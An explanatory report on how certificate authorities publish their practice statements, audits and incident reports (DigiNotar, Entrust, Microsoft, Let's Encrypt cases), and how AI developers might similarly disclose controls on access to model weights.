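# What certificate authorities publish about their controls and failures, and how far AI labs could do the same for access to model weights

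## Certificate authorities, browsers and model weights

A certificate authority (CA) is an organisation that signs the digital certificates web browsers use to recognise websites. Online banking, shopping, email and government services depend on those signatures, and a CA that loses control of its signing keys can put people at risk even if they have never heard of it. Browser makers therefore accept a CA only if it publishes how it operates and publicly reports its failures. Companies that build advanced AI models have to protect the models' weights, which are the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. These companies must also decide how much to tell outsiders about who can access the weights and about any failures of their protections.

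### What a certificate does

When a browser opens a bank's website, it has to encrypt the traffic and check that the machine at the other end belongs to the bank. Without this check, encryption would not stop an impostor from reading the traffic. The browser uses a certificate to make the check. *Latest Baseline Requirements*, the CA/Browser Forum's common rules for publicly trusted certificates, defines a certificate as an electronic document that uses a digital signature to bind a public key to an identity. On the web, the identity is usually a domain name.

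A public key is one half of a mathematically linked pair. Its owner keeps the other half, the private key, secret. Making a digital signature requires the private key, but anyone with the public key can check the signature.

A website operator generates such a pair and sends the public half to a CA along with the domain name. The CA checks that the applicant controls the domain, for instance by asking the applicant to place a random value on the site, and then signs a certificate with its own private key. The website presents this certificate to each visiting browser and proves that it holds the matching private key. The browser checks the CA's signature against its root store, a list of root certificates that each contain a CA's public key. Under Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy* (2026), a certificate from a CA that neither Chrome nor the user's own settings trust can bring up a warning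 or an error page.

In practice the chain has one more link, an intermediate key. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, forbids CAs to issue customers' certificates directly from a root. Instead, the CA uses the root key to sign certificates for intermediate keys and uses those keys for daily signing, so it can keep the root key offline most of the time.

Unless a technical constraint limits it, any CA in the root store can sign a certificate for any domain, and the browser will accept it. In 2011, an intruder used a small Dutch CA to sign a certificate for Google.

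### What a thief can do with a signing key

The Forum's rules count a private key as compromised once an unauthorised person has learned its value or has had access to it. That person can sign certificates for domains that belong to others. To exploit such a certificate, they must also redirect the victims' traffic to their own machine, for example by tampering with the system that translates domain names into network addresses. They can then read the traffic between the user and the website. *Iranians spied on using rogue DigiNotar certificates* (Virus Bulletin, 2011) explains that the user is unlikely to notice.

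The Dutch company was DigiNotar. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012), in *Black Tulip*, reconstructed the break-in for the Dutch interior ministry. The intruder entered through DigiNotar's web servers on 17 June 2011, reached the network segment that held the CA servers on 1 July, and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. The investigators identified 531 false certificates and warned that the list was incomplete. One covered Google's subdomains, and attackers used it for weeks against people in Iran. Browsers checking that certificate's status contacted DigiNotar from 298,140 distinct network addresses, 95% of them Iranian. This figure is a rough count of victims, because several people can share an address, one person can use several addresses, and some older browsers made no such checks.

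DigiNotar kept its keys in a hardware security module, a device that signs on request without revealing the key. Staff activated the keys with smartcards, and while a key was active, an intruder in control of the CA server could use it without copying it. DigiNotar could produce almost no records of when staff had activated which key. The intruder had also tampered with the logs, which were stored on servers the intruder controlled, so a lack of suspicious entries could not rule out misuse. The CA software might also have produced false certificates with the same serial numbers and dates as genuine ones. Because nobody could tell which certificates were genuine, every certificate from the affected authorities had to be withdrawn.

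### Who sets the rules

The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary group of CAs and companies whose software relies on certificates, sets the common rules. Its *Members* page lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla. The Forum has no regulatory power over anyone under its *Bylaws*. A new rule passes if at least two-thirds of the CAs voting and a majority of the software companies support it. The Forum adopted its first Baseline Requirements in November 2011, two months after DigiNotar went bankrupt, and has revised them many times since.

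Under their own terms, the Baseline Requirements bind CAs only once browser makers adopt and enforce them. Root programs enforce them. These are the teams at browser and operating-system makers that decide which CAs their software trusts, and on what conditions. Google keeps a CA in Chrome's root store only while the CA's value to Chrome's users exceeds the risk of including it. Mozilla admits CAs through a public process but may remove one at any time and for any reason, subject to an appeal to a committee within the Firefox project. Both programs require compliance with the Baseline Requirements and add conditions of their own. The current version of Mozilla's policy took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Mozilla's *CA/Root Store Policy Archive*.

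Several root programs share the Common CA Database (CCADB), where CAs record their root and intermediate certificates, with links to their audit statements and policy documents. A Certificate Policy (CP) states the requirements that a class of certificates must meet, and a Certification Practice Statement (CPS) states how the CA carries them out. Many CAs combine the two. The shared policy of the CCADB (2026) requires CAs to let anyone download these documents for free and to adhere to them strictly. Outsiders can therefore hold a CA to any commitment in its CPS, including those it made voluntarily.

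### What the auditors do

Root programs rely on independent auditors for evidence about what happens inside a CA. The auditors use either the WebTrust criteria, which come from the accounting profession, or standards from ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. CPA Canada, the Canadian accountants' body, keeps the list of enrolled WebTrust practitioners. Under WebTrust, a CA that issues website certificates needs separate audits of its general practices, its network security and its compliance with the Baseline Requirements. It needs a fourth audit if it issues "extended validation" certificates, for which it also checks the applicant's legal identity.

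Mozilla requires these audits at least once a year, with no gaps between the periods they cover, from the day the CA generates a key until Firefox no longer trusts it. If a key went unaudited for six months, no independent party could confirm that it had stayed secret.

The auditor's statement is public, and the CA must normally file it within 92 days of the end of the audit period. It identifies the auditor, the team's qualifications, the sites that the team did and did not audit, each CA certificate in scope, and every incident that occurred or remained open during the period. An incident is any failure to meet an applicable rule or the CA's own published policy, whether or not it caused harm. The CCADB policy also asks auditors to compare the CA's public incident reports with the evidence they gathered and to indicate whether the CA described the scope and cause fairly. An adverse finding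 alone does not usually lead browsers to remove a CA. This is sensible, because a CA that expected removal after any bad audit would have a strong reason to hide problems from its auditor.

### Revocation and Certificate Transparency

A CA can revoke a certificate, which cancels it before it expires. The CA announces this in a certificate revocation list, a time-stamped list that it signs and reissues regularly, and it may also run an online service that answers queries about single certificates. Mozilla requires a fresh list for website certificates at least every seven days and grants no exceptions to the revocation deadlines in the Baseline Requirements. If a false certificate is never revoked, it still stops being valid when it expires, and the maximum lifetime is getting shorter. Since March 2026 a website certificate may last at most 200 days, and the limit falls to 100 days in March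 2027 and 47 days in March 2029.

Revocation helps only with certificates that somebody knows about. In the summer of 2011 outsiders had no list of what DigiNotar had signed, and the false Google certificate stayed in use until someone posted its contents on 28 August. Google engineers later designed Certificate Transparency to make issued certificates visible to outsiders. It uses public logs. Anyone can add certificates to them, but nobody can delete them undetected. Before issuing a certificate, the CA typically submits a near-copy, the precertificate, to several logs. Each log returns a signed timestamp, and the CA embeds the timestamps in the final certificate. Chrome rejects publicly trusted certificates that lack them.

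The logs make it hard to use a false certificate unseen, because a domain's owner can watch for certificates they never requested, but they do not stop a CA from signing one. Researchers can also search the logs for certificates that break the technical rules, without asking the CA for anything. Mozilla treats a logged precertificate as a binding intent to issue, so a CA must answer for a faulty one even if it never issued the final certificate.

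### Distrust

Distrust is a root program's decision to stop accepting a CA's certificates. It makes those certificates less valuable, since website operators buy them only because browsers accept them. Once a major browser stops accepting them, visitors see a warning page and the operator has to switch to another CA.

Mozilla removed DigiNotar completely and told DigiNotar's customers to find another vendor in its security advisory (2011). Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) lists the unknown scope of the breach and DigiNotar's silence among the reasons. DigiNotar had detected and revoked some of the false certificates six weeks earlier without notifying Mozilla, even though several were for Mozilla's own add-ons site. A Dutch court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September 2011, about three weeks after the removal. Its parent, VASCO (2011), expected its own losses to be $3.3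 million to $4.8 million.

DigiNotar is an imperfect test of the sanction, because a breach on that scale might have ruined the company anyway. Entrust, a much larger firm, lost Chrome's default trust without any comparable break-in. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cited six years of compliance failures, unmet promises to improve and a lack of measurable progress, all visible in public incident reports. Chrome would stop trusting by default any Entrust certificate issued after 11 November 2024, while older ones would keep working until they expired. Chrome could set such a precise cut-off because the transparency logs provide timestamps that a CA cannot backdate.

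Seven months after Google's announcement, Entrust sold its public certificate business to a competitor, Sectigo, and continued its other businesses. In its press release, Entrust cited a sharper focus on other products and did not mention Chrome (Entrust, 2025), but the sale was very likely related to Google's announcement. Google has since used the same sanction against Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, announcing in May 2025 that it would remove default trust from both CAs (Google, *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*).

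### Model weights and who needs them

An AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is stored as a set of very large files of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model performs well, which can take thousands of specialised chips several months. Running the finished model takes far less computing. Anyone with the weights, suitable hardware and software that combines the numbers in the right order can therefore run a working copy without paying to train it.

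A developer cannot lock model weights away, because its work depends on them. Researchers save copies during training, load them for tests and adjust them to change the model's behaviour. Some researchers, such as those who study a model's internal workings, need to read the weights directly, but many others only need to send the model questions and see its answers. The systems that serve customers must hold the weights in their chips' memory, so a popular model exists in many copies across several data centres. Engineers who maintain those systems may also be able to access the copies.

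When a developer rents its computers, the cloud provider's staff control the buildings, the hardware and often the software layer beneath the developer's own. What they can reach depends on how the two companies have divided and encrypted the system. Contractors may repair machines, run security tests or evaluate models before release. Most of them do not need to copy any weights, but a badly set permission can let them. A weight-access control is any technical or organisational measure that limits who or what can read, copy or change the weights. These controls have to cover automated systems as well as people.

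Someone who stole a model's weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards. Anthropic gave this as the reason for protecting weights when it tightened its security for Claude Opus 4 in 2025. A developer can screen requests to a model on its own servers, close abusive accounts and keep records of misuse. It can do none of this on a stolen copy, and the thief can retrain the model to stop refusing requests. The developer also cannot revoke the copy the way a CA can revoke a certificate. A separate danger is that someone able to change the weights could alter how the model behaves for everyone who uses it.

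The controls Anthropic named, out of more than 100, include a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights, and limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. The rate limits work because the files are large. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. Copying it over a connection capped at 100 megabits per second would take about 44 hours, which gives the defenders time to notice.

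A thief can learn from even Anthropic's limited description of its controls to expect a second approver and monitoring of outgoing traffic. Customers, governments and rival developers learn that the controls exist, but they can't tell how low the limit on outgoing traffic is or how often Anthropic makes exceptions to the second-approver rule.

Certificate authorities have faced a similar tension between disclosure and security for years. They publish a standing description of their controls in a certification practice statement (CPS), and a dated report each time they fail to meet a rule. An AI developer could likewise publish a description of which roles and systems can reach its model weights, and report each lapse, meaning any failure of a control or departure from a stated practice, whether or not anyone exploited it. It would have to decide how much of either it could make public without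 helping a thief.

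## What a certification practice statement must say

Mozilla requires each CA to include enough detail in its certification practice statement (CPS) for Mozilla, auditors and people who rely on certificates to judge how the CA meets the rules. Much of a CPS covers who may handle the signing keys, how many people must be present and what records they leave. An AI developer describing access to its model weights would have to answer much the same questions.

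### Policies, audit reports and marketing pages

*Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate Policy and Certification Practices Framework* (Chokhani, Ford and colleagues, 2003) uses the example of a government-wide certificate policy (CP) for confidential personnel information to show how a CP differs from a certification practice statement (CPS). Each department that runs a certificate authority under that policy would write its own CPS explaining how it meets the requirements. A CP can therefore cover many organisations, while a CPS covers one and gives more detail.

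According to Mozilla's *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026), an ordinary audit report gives an independent opinion but reveals little about the specific controls or how they were tested. A CPS describes the controls, but it is the CA's own account. Auditors check the CA against both its CPS and the common rules, so a CA that promises little in its CPS gives its auditor less to test.

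Unlike a marketing claim that a company's security is strong, a CPS commits the CA, because any departure from it counts as an incident. The CA also can't quietly rewrite a promise, because it has to keep links to old versions until Firefox no longer trusts the certificates issued under them.

### The RFC 3647 outline

Engineers usually call Chokhani and colleagues' framework RFC 3647, its number in the series published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. Chokhani and Ford (1999) wrote the first version under the same title. Three more authors, two of whom worked at law firms, joined them for the 2003 revision. The framework has both legal and technical origins. Its definition of a CPS comes from the American Bar Association's guidelines on digital signatures, and members of the association helped develop the provisions on liability.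 The idea of a certificate policy grew out of earlier work on secure email.

The framework divides a CP or CPS into nine chapters:

1. Introduction
2. Publication and repository
3. Identification and authentication of applicants
4. The life cycle of a certificate, from application to revocation
5. Facilities, management and operational controls
6. Technical security controls
7. The technical profiles of certificates and revocation lists
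8. Compliance audits
9. Other business and legal matters

Chokhani and colleagues intended this outline to be flexible, but Mozilla requires every CPS to include all of its sections and subsections. The fixed numbering makes CAs easy to compare. For example, section 6.2.2 always covers control of private keys by several people.

Chapter 5 starts with the buildings, covering the construction of high-security rooms, how people move between zones, fire, water damage, waste disposal and off-site backups. The CA then identifies its trusted roles, the jobs with power over its systems, such as system administrator or security officer. It should state how many people each task needs and which roles one person may not combine. The part on personnel covers background checks, training, job rotation, penalties for unauthorised actions and controls on contractors. Another part covers which events the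 CA logs, how long it keeps the logs, who can view them and what prevents anyone from tampering with them, as the intruder at DigiNotar did.

In Chapter 6, which covers the keys, Chokhani and colleagues list eleven questions about protecting a private key, including who backs it up, when it may leave its hardware module and who can destroy it. One is whether the key is under "n out of m" control and, if so, what n and m are. Under this kind of control, m people each hold part of the means of using the key, and at least n of them must act together. A three-out-of-five scheme withstands two dishonest employees and still works when two are away. Another question is who can activate the key, how they do it and how long it then stays active. The duration mattered at DigiNotar because the intruder could use any key that was active.

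A CA with nothing to state under a heading writes "No Stipulation". Chokhani and colleagues preferred this to leaving the heading out, because it shows that the writer considered the topic. But they let the phrase mean either that the document imposes no requirement or that it makes no disclosure, so a reader could not tell whether a CA had no rule or had one and kept it private. Mozilla allows the phrase only to mean that the document imposes no requirement, and it forbids blank sections. Mozilla's *CA/CP-CPS Guidance*, which explains the policy without adding to it, encourages CAs to give a short reason, such as that they do not issue the relevant type of certificate. It also warns them against using the phrase to avoid describing practices that matter.

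### What Let's Encrypt publishes

The non-profit Internet Security Research Group (ISRG) runs Let's Encrypt, one of the largest CAs, which issues free certificates automatically. In version 6.1 of its combined CP/CPS, ISRG (2026) requires anyone who can materially affect the CA's systems to hold one of three trusted roles. Administrators design, build and operate the systems, software engineers help to design and build them but have less access, and managers make decisions about the CA's operations. Before taking a trusted role, a person must pass a background check that covers at least their criminal record and employment history. Everyone in a trusted role repeats their training each year. ISRG also bars anyone who can deploy software to the CA's systems from adding code to the core software on their own.

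ISRG requires at least two people in trusted roles to be present for "a number of tasks". It gives two examples, generating keys and entering the areas that house running CA systems, but does not list the rest.

ISRG requires "multiple people" in trusted roles for both physical and logical access to any copy of the CA's private keys, including backups. The section's standard heading contains the words "n out of m", but ISRG doesn't give either number, so the requirement could mean two out of two people or five out of nine. ISRG says only that it activates keys using the mechanisms supplied by the maker of its hardware modules. It doesn't say who activates a key or how long the key stays active.

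ISRG keeps audit logs for at least as long as section 5.4.3 of the Baseline Requirements specifies, so a reader has to open a second document to find the minimum retention period. ISRG writes "No stipulation" under the heading for how often it processes the logs. Elsewhere it says that operations and engineering staff monitor the logs and that it investigates signs of attempted breaches, but it does not commit to any frequency.

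Most of its other uses of the phrase are harmless. Twenty-one concern the renewal, re-keying and modification of certificates, for which ISRG has no separate procedure because it treats each request as an application for a new certificate.

ISRG gives exact figures for some of its controls. It commits to fixing critical vulnerabilities within 96 hours and high-risk ones within a month. It scans for vulnerabilities at least every three months, and each quarter it checks a random sample of at least 3% of the certificates it has issued since its last audit period. It tells readers more about how fast it repairs its systems than about how many people could together misuse a key.

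### Citing a rule without describing a practice

In April 2026 Ben Wilson of Mozilla's root program opened a public debate on new rules for these documents. He wrote in *MRSP 3.1* (Wilson, 2026) that many CAs had come to cite sections of the Baseline Requirements without clearly describing how they met them. Every CA in Mozilla's root store has to follow the Baseline Requirements anyway, so readers learn nothing from a promise to follow them. The rules also leave CAs choices. For example, a CA may check that an applicant controls a domain by any of several methods, each with its own weaknesses, and readers can't tell which it uses if it cites only the rule. ISRG names the three methods it uses for domain names and the two it uses for numerical internet addresses.

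Mozilla responded with section 3.3 of its current Root Store Policy, version 3.1. CAs have until 1 July 2027 to meet most of the new requirements for the certification practice statement (CPS).

Mozilla now expects a CPS to let "a technically competent reviewer" determine the CA's implementation commitments, see which certificates each practice applies to and assess whether the CA conforms to the rules. An implementation commitment is a published statement of what an operator does to meet a requirement, specific enough for someone to check. A CA with excellent controls can therefore fall short if it describes them badly or scatters its commitments across documents whose scope is unclear. Mozilla lets a CA omit details whose publication would materially increase the risk to the CA's security, provided the reviewer can still understand the commitments.

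Stricter wording rules apply to practices that materially affect how a CA issues, validates and revokes certificates or reports their status. The CA must describe these practices in explicit, bounded and verifiable terms. An explicit statement makes clear what the CA does, and a bounded one gives limits or thresholds where they apply. A statement is verifiable if someone independent can evaluate it from documents, an audit or other objective evidence. Mozilla illustrates the rules with pairs of weak and strong statements, six of which are condensed here.

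| Weak wording | Stronger wording |
|---|---|
| The CA may perform additional verification. | Before issuing an extended validation certificate, the CA verifies the applicant's legal, physical and operational existence, its authority over the domain and the authority of the person asking. |
| The CA reviews access rights periodically. | The CA reviews logical access rights to its issuance systems at least quarterly. |
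| The CA keeps audit logs for an appropriate period. | The CA keeps audit logs for its issuance systems for at least seven years. |
| The CA monitors security as appropriate. | The security operations centre continuously monitors security events that affect issuance systems. |
| The CA maintains strong security controls. | The CA requires multi-factor authentication for everyone with administrative access to issuance systems. |
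| The CA processes revocation requests promptly. | The CA processes revocation requests within the time limits in section 4.9.1.1 of the Baseline Requirements. |

Several of these examples concern staff access and logs, so Mozilla evidently expects certificate authorities to be precise about who can access the issuance systems as well as about the certificates.

The policy bars a CA from using words such as "periodically", "promptly", "as appropriate" and "a few" in place of a definite figure, but only where the CA could reasonably specify one. The guidance adds other words, including "regularly", "reasonable" and "sufficient". Mozilla uses such wording itself when it asks CAs to update their documents "within a reasonable period of time" after a practice changes.

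As the last row of the table shows, Mozilla lets a CA promise to meet a time limit by citing the outside rule that sets it. ISRG's statement on log retention is a borderline case because it has the same form as Mozilla's approved wording for revocation, but Mozilla's example for logs gives a number of years. ISRG could easily print the number, since the minimum is already public. The phrase "multiple people" is harder to defend because no outside rule cited there supplies the missing figures.

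By July 2027 each CA must also publish its CPS as structured text, such as Markdown. The CA must keep the CPS in a public repository, or an equivalent system, that preserves its version history. Readers can then use software to compare versions line by line and see what changed and when, without asking the CA. Mozilla already requires a review at least every 365 days. The CA records each review with a new version number and a dated entry in the change log, even if it changed nothing else.

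Let's Encrypt is well ahead of this deadline. ISRG drafts its CP/CPS in a public GitHub repository, and the document's revision table lists twelve versions since May 2023. The January 2025 entry includes a change to the trusted roles, so an outsider can compare the versions before and after to see what changed.

### When the certificates do not match the text

The Baseline Requirements give CAs a reason to keep their CPSs vague. If a CA learns that it issued a certificate in breach of its own CPS, it generally has to revoke that certificate within five days. Each exact statement in the CPS therefore gives the CA another way to breach it. A CA can avoid this added risk by promising only to follow the Baseline Requirements.

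Microsoft, which runs a CA that issues certificates for its own services and customers, faced serious consequences for one wrong statement in its CPS. Microsoft (2024) published version 3.2.4 of the 122-page document in July 2024. Its staff had introduced the error while reformatting the text into tables. According to one entry, certificates with RSA keys, a common type of public key, did not include "keyEncipherment", a setting that allows a website's key to encrypt other keys. Microsoft's certificates had always included the setting, and the company had never planned to remove it.

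The faulty text stayed in force for nine months, until Microsoft replaced it on 21 April 2025. Four days later, an outside researcher reported that certificates did not match the CPS. Replacing the text did not fix the breach, because the revocation rule covers any certificate that does not comply with the CPS under which the CA issued it. Microsoft's public incident report, *Failure to Revoke in 5 Days for 1962829*, gives a total of 100,322,979 affected certificates, of which 75,361,465 were still valid.

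Microsoft missed the five-day deadline, which counted as a separate incident. It explained that revoking every certificate at once would produce revocation lists of more than 600 megabytes, which some software could not process. It planned instead to revoke in weekly batches until 15 November 2025 and keep each list below 10 megabytes, although many certificates would expire before Microsoft revoked them. By its first progress update, it had revoked 11,000 certificates and had about 72 million left to revoke. The clean-up caused another incident on 5 June, when Microsoft revoked 25,000 certificates with the wrong reason code, as it reported in *Incorrect Revocation Reason Code* (2025).

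One commenter on the report compared the exercise to recalling washing machines because of a typo in the manual. The comparison is fair as a judgement about danger, because the certificates were correct and a widely used version of the web's encryption protocol required the disputed setting. Another commenter said that Entrust's removal had begun with a similar event, and a third noted that inconvenience to customers was no longer an accepted reason for delay.

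There is a better reason for the strict rule than precedent: without it, a CA could excuse any mismatch by declaring its CPS mistaken, and nothing in the document would bind it. Microsoft's conduct shows how natural that excuse is. The company admitted that it had at first seen the error as a documentation problem, and that this had delayed its report.

The typo also showed that Microsoft could not have revoked 75 million certificates quickly for any reason, including an attack. Microsoft had known since its CA began that its undivided revocation lists were a risk, but it had not finished splitting them. It considered revoking the intermediate certificates above the affected ones, but had no replacements ready that older devices would accept. Revoking tens of millions of sound certificates was out of proportion to a wrong table entry, but it was better for Microsoft to discover the obstacle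 because of a typo than after a break-in.

A certificate authority whose CPS is stricter than the Baseline Requirements may have to report certificates that the Requirements allow. In July 2025 Microsoft discovered that 784 certificates lacked a field called Basic Constraints. The Baseline Requirements make the field optional, but Microsoft's CPS required it, so Microsoft had to report the omission. Microsoft's *End Entity Certificate Mis-issuance against CPS (BasicConstraints)* (2025) records that the company revoked all 784 certificates the day after it discovered the problem.

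The same case supports Mozilla's argument for detail. Microsoft found the 784 certificates through monitoring it was adding because of the earlier mismatch. A profile is a field-by-field description of a certificate, and it lets software check each certificate against it, ideally before the CA issues the certificate. Mozilla says that "the profile should match the certificate, and the certificate should match the profile". A vague profile would protect the CA from some incidents but make its real errors harder to find.

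Both mismatches involved fields that anyone can read in a certificate. Outsiders cannot see whether two people entered the key room or whether the CA still has last year's logs, so they depend on the auditor or the CA to reveal those broken promises. A CA that wrote vaguely for fear of exposure would therefore be vaguest about its technical profiles. But ISRG is exact about its profiles and vague about its keyholders. Concern for security, or habit, probably explains this better than fear of incidents does.

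### The request for more time

Few of the CA staff who joined Wilson's debate objected to the content of the new rules, but they worried about making mistakes while carrying them out. On 12 May 2026 Trevoli Ponds-White of Amazon, which runs a CA, welcomed the changes but asked for a later date for the section on implementation commitments. Wilson proposed 15 October 2026. Martijn Katerbarg, speaking for another CA, then asked for July 2027, the date Apple had proposed for its own similar changes. Katerbarg argued that both sets of changes would require extensive reviews of several documents, that errors in a CPS can have a large impact, and that a "rush job" would be "a recipe for disaster". Wilson agreed 15 minutes later.

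This request for a later deadline had a sound basis, even though CAs have an obvious interest in delay. Microsoft's staff introduced the error while reformatting a CPS, and Mozilla was about to require many CAs to reformat theirs.

The extra year makes a slip less likely but doesn't change the penalty for one. A CA can protect itself further by committing to modest limits. If it reviews access rights every month, it can promise to do so "at least quarterly", which allows for a missed review. Mozilla's examples use "at least" this way. The promise is true and an auditor can check it, but readers learn only the minimum the CA commits to, which may be well below what it usually does.

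## What counts as an incident and what the public report contains

A CA that breaks a commitment in its certification practice statement (CPS) has to report the failure publicly, even if it harmed nobody. The CA files the report in Bugzilla, Mozilla's issue tracker, where anyone can read it and ask questions. Mozilla (2025) reported roughly 160 compliance incidents in the year to May 2025.

### Incidents, breaches, vulnerabilities and audit findings

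The CCADB's *Incident Reporting Guidelines* (2023) set the rules for these reports. The current version, 3.2, took effect on 20 March 2026. It defines an incident as a CA's failure to meet a commitment in its own policies, the CA/Browser Forum's requirements, the CCADB policy or the policy of any root program that applies to it.

An event can count as an incident even if nobody attacked the CA and nobody was harmed. In April 2026, a CA called Certainly tested how fast it could issue certificates and overloaded its own logging system. djeffery (2026) reported for the company in *Certainly: Missing audit log entries* that 5,868 certificates lacked some or all of their log entries. All but one came from the test, and all had expired by the time of the report. IdenTrust (2024) disclosed that its staff ran the wrong command while creating a new intermediate certificate and produced a root certificate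 instead.

A breach involves an intruder. SecurityWeek described one at DigiCert, another CA, in April 2026. The attacker used a customer chat to send support staff a malicious file disguised as a screenshot, infected two machines and obtained software-signing certificates through the support portal. A breach usually leads to an incident report, but a CA can have many incidents without a breach. *Root Cause Review of CA Incidents (Jan–Feb 2026)*, by Ben Wilson of Mozilla, found no widespread cryptographic failure or recklessness. Most of the weaknesses were where CAs' systems had to support their duties to publish and report.

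A vulnerability is a weakness that somebody could exploit, and a CA can have one without breaking any rule. According to Mozilla's *CA/Bug Triage*, CAs must report serious vulnerabilities to Mozilla privately, and this private report does not replace any public incident report they owe.

Certificate authorities must now file an incident report for every audit finding, meaning any deviation that an auditor has recorded. In 2024 Sectigo's auditors found that three employees had received accounts on its certificate systems before completing their recorded training, and two others before Sectigo finished checking their criminal records. Katerbarg explained in *Sectigo* that internal auditors had noticed the late checks nine months earlier but had not considered them a breach of the certification practice statement (CPS). The CPS promised background checks that "may include" a criminal record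 search, so Sectigo had technically complied with it.

According to the guidelines, a report does not generally indicate serious problems at a CA, and the quality of a CA's reports matters more than their number. Antonios Chariton gave a good reason for this in reply to *Request for Input*, in which Clint Wilson (2023) asked on behalf of the CCADB's steering committee how to improve the reports. Chariton wrote that companies that report everything are usually punished while their competitors stay silent, and considered a CA that hides its incidents far more dangerous than one that keeps making mistakes but admits and fixes them.

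Mozilla's root program says in *CA/Responding To An Incident* that its confidence in a CA depends partly on how many incidents the CA has and how severe they are, and to a significant extent on how quickly and how well the CA responds. Mozilla expects responses to minor incidents to be as prompt and as good as responses to serious ones, because even a minor incident tests whether the CA's response process works.

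### From first disclosure to closure

Within 72 hours of becoming aware of an incident, the CA must publish a preliminary or full report, or reply to a preliminary report that an outsider has already filed. The preliminary template has only three fields: a description, the rules the CA broke and the source of the discovery. The CA must also disclose the known impact and state whether it has contained the problem, for instance by stopping issuance.

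These early figures are often incomplete. If they prove wrong, the CA must publish a correction explaining when it detected each change, what caused the mistake and how it will avoid another. A CA can therefore report before it knows everything, but it can't later raise a low estimate without explaining why.

The CA must publish the full report within 14 days of the first disclosure, and so at most 17 days after it learned of the incident. It must respond to every question or comment within seven days, even if only to say when a full answer will follow. It also posts progress updates every seven days, unless a root program has set another date. When it completes, changes or delays a promised action, it posts an update within three days.

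A CA must file an additional report if it misses a deadline for revoking certificates (as Microsoft did), if its investigation uncovers another incident with a different cause, or if the problem returns after the first report is closed. Each report has to make sense on its own.

Once the CA has completed every action and answered every question, it posts a short closing summary and asks for the report to be closed. A moderator makes a final call for comments before closing it.

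### When the report itself is late

A CA that misses one of these deadlines has broken a requirement, so the delay is itself an incident. NETLOCK (2026) learned of an incident on 16 June 2026 and first disclosed it on 3 July, about 14 days after the 72-hour limit. In March 2026 IdenTrust opened two more incidents over its handling of a single report. One was for publishing the full version late, as it acknowledged in *Full Incident Report for bug 2016585 was not published within 14 days*. The other was for failing to post an update within three days of completing an action. IdenTrust (2026) said an outside commenter had pointed out this second failure.

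The Chinese authority CFCA had a longer history of delays. In March 2025 its representative admitted in *CFCA* (songxinlei, 2025) that the company had repeatedly failed to answer questions within seven days, and listed 27 missed replies and broken promises across three reports. The longest gap ran from 12 September 2024 to 13 February 2025. CFCA said it had lacked a plan, supervision and staff, and promised to assign more people and check Bugzilla at least twice a week. A commenter warned that adding people could make responsibilities unclear and suggested automatic alarms instead. CFCA then built a daily reminder, and Mozilla scheduled the report for closure in April.

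In January 2026 CFCA was late again. It had published the full report on another incident 14 days after the deadline. An outsider noticed, and CFCA had to open a new incident about the delay, which songxinlei attributed to a misunderstanding of the guidelines. The daily reminder might not have helped, because CFCA had designed it to track the latest comment from outside the company, while the deadline is 14 days after the CA's first disclosure.

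If late reports did not count as incidents, a CA could delay bad news until it no longer mattered. DigiNotar kept quiet about its false certificates for six weeks while attackers were using one of them. The rule does take up the time of people who are already behind. CFCA said that most of the late replies it admitted to in 2025 came while its staff were busy with other incidents, mainly a large revocation. A missed deadline does not lead directly to removal. Mozilla says that departing from its reporting practices is not by itself grounds for a sanction, though doing so without a good reason may lower its opinion of the CA.

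### How outsiders take part

Anyone with credible evidence can file an incident report. Mozilla's *CA/Incident Dashboard* links to the public form, which is for compliance problems that pose no imminent security concern. An outsider only has to describe the problem and cite the relevant rules, and the CA then has to respond. People may use accounts that do not reveal their name or employer, and a CA must not name someone who alerted it unless that person agrees.

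Outsiders can find incidents by spotting problems in a CA's public code, as one developer did with a June 2025 incident at Let's Encrypt. The CA had deployed a version of its software containing a change that no second person had approved (Jsha, 2025, *Let's Encrypt*). This counted as an incident because the CA's CPS promises peer review of code, even though no certificates were affected.

Mike Shaver, a frequent commenter, asked why Let's Encrypt had not stopped issuing certificates while it assessed the change. Jsha replied that the first person to respond had written the change and knew at once that it only removed unused code. Shaver also asked why Let's Encrypt was not revoking the certificates issued while it was breaking its own stated practice. Jsha answered that the certificates complied with the CPS and the Baseline Requirements. Shaver had also suggested blocking unreviewed changes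 automatically. While looking into this, the engineers found that their code-hosting service could block releases containing such changes, and they turned that feature on.

Public questioning works only if people are willing to take part. In a report titled *DigiCert: Threat of legal action to stifle Bugzilla discourse*, Sectigo complained that DigiCert had threatened to sue over comments by one of Sectigo's representatives. The two companies compete, so Sectigo had its own interest in publicising the threat, but it was right that a critic with less money might stop asking questions.

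### The full report, field by field

The summary identifies the CA, the incident and the rules broken. It also gives the dates when the failure began, when the CA noticed it and when it ended. A long gap between the first two dates suggests weak monitoring. The CA has to label the source as "Self Reported", "Third Party Reported" or "Audit", which helps readers judge how often it catches its own mistakes. But the labels are imprecise. The CA Certainly, for example, found its missing log entries during its annual audit and chose "Self Reported".

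Under "Impact", the CA states how many certificates were affected, how many are still valid and what types they are. It must also publish the full list, describe how outsiders can find every affected certificate, or explain why that is impossible. With the list or the method, researchers can check the CA's count against the Certificate Transparency logs. The CA also explains whether it stopped issuing certificates and why. The template measures damage to certificates much better than exposure of a system, because after a failure of access control the certificate counts are usually zero and readers have to rely on the CA's written explanation.

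The timeline has to start before the discovery and include any change of policy, process or software that contributed to the failure. It should be accurate to the minute. Readers can see from it how long the flaw existed and how quickly staff reacted. Let's Encrypt deployed the unreviewed code on 12 June, received the outside developer's report at 19:46 on 16 June and began its response ten minutes later.

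The CA then lists related incidents from at least the past two years, including those at other CAs. This shows whether the CA has made the same mistake before or could have learned from another CA's.

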